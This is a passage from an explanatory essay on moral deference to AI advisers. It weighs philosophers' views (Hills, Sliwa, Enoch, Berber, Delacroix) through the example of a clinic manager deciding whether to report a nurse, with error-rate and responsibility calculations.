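If patients do better while nurses follow the software, it may not matter to the patients that the nurses judge less well without it. Suppose the clinic's software likewise gives moral advice that is reliably better than the manager's own judgement. It recommends reporting the nurse, and the manager reports her without understanding why that is right. The neighbour learns who opened his file, and the nurse gets the same treatment as last year's receptionist. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with a decision like this, though most of their arguments are about advice from other people.

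### Hills on moral understanding

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) starts with someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody objects if this person asks a friend whether animals can suffer and believes the answer, or hears the friend's arguments and weighs them. But many people find it odd to ask "Is it wrong?" and simply believe the answer. Hills calls a moral answer given without reasons pure moral testimony.

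The friend could be mistaken, but so could the person asking, so unreliability does not explain why people should make up their own minds. Hills's explanation is that a bare answer can give someone moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. A manager who understands why the breach calls for a report can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it does
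- explain it in their own words
- conclude that they should report it from the fact that the neighbour has a right to know who read his file
- draw the right conclusion from the reasons in a similar case, such as a pharmacist who looks up a singer's prescriptions
- give the right reason when told that they should report the nurse
- give the right reason when told what to do about the pharmacist

A manager who has memorised the software's explanation may handle the nurse's case well but fail on the pharmacist's. People acquire understanding through practice and rarely by being told.

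Hills thinks moral understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because a morally worthy action is the right action done for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper means well, but is responding to the advice and not to what makes cheating customers wrong.

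Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, argues that the loss is one of character. A virtuous person's feelings, motives and beliefs fit together, but a manager who takes the neighbour's rights on trust may feel nothing about them. Hills replies that people who judge for themselves can feel just as little, and that trusting good advice may be a first step towards caring.

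None of this shows that the manager should ignore the software. Howell allows that deferring might almost always be right, since not deferring carries a greater risk of acting wrongly, and yet still be second best. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly objects that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. Hills largely accepts this. Someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not try to imitate a temperate person who has one, and some people with poor moral judgement likewise do better to find a good adviser and obey. Hills and her critics therefore disagree more about how much people lose by deferring than about whether they may ever do it.

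*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) agrees with a moderate version of the worry but argues that all the main explanations of it fail, including the one based on understanding.

### McGrath's puzzle and Sliwa's defence

The oddness of moral deference is a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist and some are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to them should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. McGrath sets out this puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). She points out that we can test a supposed moral expert only with our own moral reasoning, whereas we can check many other experts' claims independently. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, instead think moral deference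 seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to know the answer than we are.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that nothing is wrong with moral deference as such and that people do it all the time. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They know the parents would gladly agree, so their question is only about fairness. They ask a friend because they would otherwise have to pay the difference themselves and don't trust their own judgement. People also defer to those with more practice. Telling bullying from teasing may be like reading an X-ray, which takes experience with many examples.

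Sliwa adds that thinking further after getting good advice can do harm, because people may rationalise the advice away. This is awkward for process-guiding systems, since a manager who likes the nurse might spend an hour with EthXpert finding reasons to reject a recommendation that was right.

Sliwa argues that in the examples that make moral deference look bad, the problem is something other than the deference. A man sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. It is disturbing that he needs to ask, but since he does, asking is the best thing he can do. A woman who always consults her mother so that she can blame her mother later is avoiding responsibility. Someone who gives up meat on a friend's word has relied on one side of a dispute, when an equally sensible friend would have said the opposite. The owner of a possible Monet would make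 the same mistake by believing the first expert who called it genuine.

Sliwa also has a good reply to McGrath. People cannot independently check their own moral judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's. Similarly, nobody can test another person's eyesight without relying on their own senses.

This defence applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Thoughtful people disagree about the nurse, so on Sliwa's own account the manager should not decide her case on one adviser's word. Hills would give much the same advice for a different reason. Sliwa and Hills would disagree only if the manager had good grounds to believe that this adviser was right about cases like the nurse's.

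### Enoch's argument with two error rates

Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If an expert is less likely to be wrong, deferring can be admirable and even obligatory.

Suppose each of the clinic's cases has two possible answers and only one is right. The manager is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the software in 5. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1 case (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). They disagree in 23 cases. The software is right in 19 of those and the manager in 4.

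A manager could also follow the software only when its reasons are convincing. Suppose the manager is convinced in 14 of the 19 cases where the software is right and in 1 of the 4 where it is wrong. The manager then rejects 5 good recommendations, accepts 1 bad one, and still decides wrongly in the case where both were wrong from the start.

| What the manager does | Wrong decisions in 100 cases |
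|---|---|
| Decides alone | 20 |
| Always follows the software | 5 |
| Follows it only when its reasons are convincing | 7 |

Enoch's argument is strong against deciding alone, which leads to 15 more wrong decisions than deferring, but much weaker against insisting on reasons, which leads to only 2 more. If the manager were convinced in 17 of the 19 cases, the number of wrong decisions from insisting on reasons would fall to 4, making it the safest policy. If the manager were hard to convince, the number would be much closer to that from deciding alone.

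Doubts about the software also weaken the argument. If there is a 60% chance that its error rate is 5% and a 40% chance that it is 40%, perhaps because the company tested it on easy cases, the manager should expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19 wrong decisions per 100, so deferring would hardly help. Even if the error rate is 5%, deferring would not help if each of the software's mistakes did four times as much harm as each of the manager's. Enoch's condition that other things are equal allows for such differences, but they may be hard to measure.

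Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, because it may lack the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. A manager who sees for themselves how the nurse wronged the neighbour will probably feel for the neighbour. A manager who defers wants to do the right thing, whatever it is, but may not feel anything for the neighbour. Enoch does not think this makes deference wrong.

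### When the adviser is a machine

Hills's objection applies most clearly to a system like METHAD, which returns a number between 0 and 1. A chatbot gives reasons, and a user who follows them may come to understand the answer. It could also invent a case about a pharmacist and ask the manager to apply the same reasons to it. But in several of the experiments on moral advice, people followed a bare recommendation as readily as one with an argument, so we can't assume that users who are given reasons use them. The artificial moral advisor partly avoids the objection because it applies criteria that users have chosen and may well understand.

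McGrath's worry about testing experts is partly eased for machines, because a machine can answer thousands of test cases, far more than a human adviser would. But disputed cases still have no agreed answers to check it against. If a machine somehow proved its superiority, it would no longer be anyone's peer, so if Davia and Palmira are right, deferring to it should stop seeming suspicious. If deference still seemed suspicious, their explanation would be incomplete.

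Software usually knows only what the manager tells it, so the manager's friendship with the nurse can bias its advice, even though software looks like a good adviser by Sliwa's standards because it is not the nurse's friend itself. Software also makes bad motives for asking easier to act on, since people can use it as a moral buffer and blame it without meeting any objection. Sliwa describes a timid woman who defers to her husband on every moral decision, and thinks the problem is that she has given up deciding at all. A chatbot could make this kind of deference easier, because it is more patient and more constantly available than most husbands.

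The philosopher Robert Sparrow rejects machines as ethical advisers. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* explains that he distinguishes ethical advice from theoretical advice, which guides beliefs and can come from any reliable expert. Sparrow thinks we should rely on ethical advice only if the adviser meets further requirements, and that AI cannot meet them. This would rule out deferring to the clinic's software even if it never made an error. A machine could still point out something the manager had missed, since the manager can check a reason regardless of where it came from.

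On deference in general, Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but that users should treat their output as one reason within their total evidence. Sliwa says much the same about human advisers. If a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should still take into account that cyanide is poisonous.

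When the software and the manager disagree, the software is right in 19 of 23 cases, or 83%. But the manager is probably much more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose the manager is right 99% of the time about staff they have supervised for years, while the software is still right 95% of the time. In a disagreement about one of those people, the probability that the manager is right is (0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or about 84%. A manager who always deferred to the software because it is more accurate overall would be wrong in most of these disagreements. However, many people who feel 99% sure are right less than 99% of the time.

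### Less harm, or people who remain moral agents

*Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (Berber, 2023) describes what could happen if such advice spread. In this scenario, machines come to make fewer wrong decisions than people. Because people find moral decisions stressful and fear blame, they gladly let the machines decide and only approve the results. It also becomes hard to say who is responsible. A banker who refuses a loan can say the system is better at judging than any banker, its engineers can say they did their best, and the legislators who allowed it can say human bankers were worse. People could end up as mere moral patients, whom others can help or harm but who no longer make moral decisions. Humanity would then have to choose between a world with less wrongdoing and a world in which people remain moral agents.

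Berber compares this to a traditional explanation of why a good God allows evil. On this view, God could have prevented human wrongdoing only by denying people free will, and free will is worth the harm that comes with it. By the same reasoning, it might seem that we should keep making our own decisions and accept the harm. Berber notes that the comparison is imperfect, because people who hand over their decisions still have free will and could change their minds.

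The understanding and moral worth that Hills describes belong mainly to the person deciding, while most of the wrong decisions in Enoch's argument harm other people. As in the argument about practice, the manager's mistakes harm the nurse. Sliwa thinks that someone who refuses reliable advice to make their own action more worthy deserves extra blame.

People have more freedom to work out a moral question without help when they are the ones who would suffer from a mistake. Suppose a woman promised her dying father to look after his allotment and now wonders whether she may give it up. A chatbot might be more likely to get the answer right, but hardly anyone else would suffer if she worked it out herself and got it wrong. She may reasonably care more about understanding what she owed her father than about reducing her chance of error. The clinic manager cannot make that choice, because the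 nurse would suffer from the manager's mistake.

Berber considers handing decisions to machines, banning the machines, and having them give advice with explanations while people decide. The last option is the most attractive in theory, but Berber doubts that it always works. In an emergency, people may die while the system waits for a person to decide. Adequate explanations may be unavailable, and it is unclear when someone should overrule a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. In the worked example, at least, most of the conflict between good decisions and understanding disappears, because a manager who insists on convincing reasons avoids 13 of the 15 mistakes that always deferring to the system would avoid.

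Berber also points out that people already give up some of their moral agency to the law. They do not settle their disputes by force, because they are biased in their own favour, and most of us consider this an achievement of civilisation. But a court gives the decision to another person, who must hear both sides and usually give reasons. Moral agency passes to the judge instead of disappearing, so the example supports asking an impartial colleague more clearly than it supports obeying software.

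### Answering to the people affected

A person is answerable for a decision if they can justify it to those it harms. Suppose the nurse asks why she is losing her job. The manager might say, "The software is wrong in 5 such cases out of 100, and I am wrong in 20." That is a respectable reason to follow the software, but nothing the nurse says about her own case can rebut it.

The manager might instead say that the neighbour has a right to know and that the clinic reported a receptionist for the same thing. The nurse could reply that the receptionist was looking for gossip, or that she herself confessed to the neighbour last night and he forgave her. The manager then has to work out whether the new fact changes the answer. Hills tests this ability with a similar case. Being able to answer the nurse is a better reason for the manager to seek understanding than the wish to act worthily, because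 it benefits the person the decision may harm.

The manager could enter the new fact and read out a new recommendation, but would then only be relaying information between the nurse and the software. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish explaining how an AI system reached its output from justifying the decision. A list of the software's weights would explain the output without justifying the decision.

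Answerability does not require the manager to have thought of the reasons first, or even to be the one who gives them, since an appeal panel could hear the nurse. Deciding without a computer does not guarantee answerability either, because a manager who acted on a first impression may have no better reason to give her. Few patients mind that doctors rely on laboratory tests whose workings the doctors could not explain, but those tests settle questions of fact. The nurse and the manager may agree on every fact and still disagree about what the clinic owes her.

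Legal services raise the same issue on a larger scale. In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that people need expert help they can afford, and that their "primary need is only for a reliable outcome". In *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?*, Delacroix replies that this is true of expertise in general. A climber's life may depend on a mountain guide, yet nobody calls guiding a profession in the way they do law or medicine. She thinks these professions are different because their clients are vulnerable in a particular way. Someone accused of murder may struggle to see themselves, or be seen by others, as anything but "the murderer". Divorce, sudden poverty or a grave illness can also take away a person's sense of having a say in who they are. A lawyer who treats such a client like a child or an object makes this worse, and Delacroix thinks that threatens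 the client's standing as a moral equal, even if the lawyer wins the case.

The nurse is the manager's employee, not a client, but she is vulnerable in a similar way, because she may go from being a nurse to someone who spied on a neighbour. An automatic message could reliably give her the correct decision, but she would have no chance to say who she is.

Delacroix concedes that plenty of evidence supports the Susskinds' complaint that the professions are failing, including the charge that they disempower people. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer gets neither respect nor a reliable outcome, and even a paying client may feel more like a child with a hurried solicitor than with software that doesn't rush them. Her argument therefore shows what legal software should protect more convincingly than it shows that only lawyers can protect it. She wants systems that help lawyers meet their responsibility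 to clients.

### How responsible people are, and how responsible they feel

Clinics often deal with answerability by naming a person who makes the final decision. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how much such a person contributes. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about a person's choice that remains once we know what the system recommended:

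responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's choice, Y is the recommendation, and H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the clinic's software recommends reporting in half of all cases, and the manager follows recommendations to report as often as recommendations not to. Before we see the recommendation, the manager's choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If the manager follows 90% of recommendations, the uncertainty after we see the recommendation is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

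| Recommendations the manager follows | Manager's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

In two laboratory experiments, participants sorted items into two categories with the help of systems of varying quality. Douer and Meyer calculated how much responsibility people would have if they used each system optimally, then compared this with participants' behaviour and with how much they felt they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both. However, people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

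Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a far superior system will contribute little, even if the organisation formally gives them a major role. If the clinic buys excellent software and declares the manager responsible, the manager may add little and feel that they have added little. The nurse could then complain to the manager, but the manager might not be able to answer her.

However, the measure captures only how much a person causes the outcome, not whether they understand the decision or deserve blame for it. A manager who thinks through every case and independently agrees with the software 99% of the time scores the same 8% as one who clicks "accept" on 99 of 100 recommendations. A manager who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 100%. The participants were also sorting items with correct answers, not making decisions they would have to justify to someone who had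 lost a job.

### What the facts would not settle

Good research could settle much of this dispute. It could show how often the manager and the software disagree, how often good reasons convince the manager, and whether years of deferring weaken the manager's judgement. It could also show whether people who lose out from a decision prefer to hear it from a person.

Even then, some people would accept two more wrong decisions in a hundred so that the manager understood every decision, and others would not. Hills thinks understanding is part of a moral ideal, while Sliwa says that doing the right thing is what ultimately matters. We could not find out by experiment how many mistakes the ideal is worth. Delacroix and the Susskinds could agree on every client's outcome and satisfaction and still disagree about whether a lawyer owed the client something more. The software's error rate on cases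 like the nurse's is not purely factual either.

It is easier to agree on particular decisions. When an employee looks up an ex-wife's address, the manager can let the software file the report, and even Hills should have little objection, because the manager already understands why filing it is right. But not everyone would agree to a general rule that software may handle routine decisions and people should make the life-shaping ones. Enoch's argument is strongest when the stakes are high, because wrong decisions do the most harm then. Berber's hypothetical suggestion nearly reverses the rule, accepting automation where it could save hundreds of lives and refusing it where the only gain is money.

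It helps to ask separately how much is at stake and whether anyone can show that the advice is reliable.

| | Reliability can be shown | Thoughtful people disagree about the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake for others | Let the software decide and check a sample | Let people work it out for themselves if they want to |
| A great deal at stake for others | Follow the software unless there is strong evidence against it, and have someone who can explain the decision | Use the software to find missed facts and arguments, and have a person decide and answer for it |

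Hills, Sliwa and Enoch could probably accept something like this, though Sparrow would object to following a machine on any moral question. The nurse's case belongs at the bottom right. If someone could show that the software was right about cases like hers, Enoch would want to move her case to the left, but Delacroix would still want the manager to sit down with her and explain.
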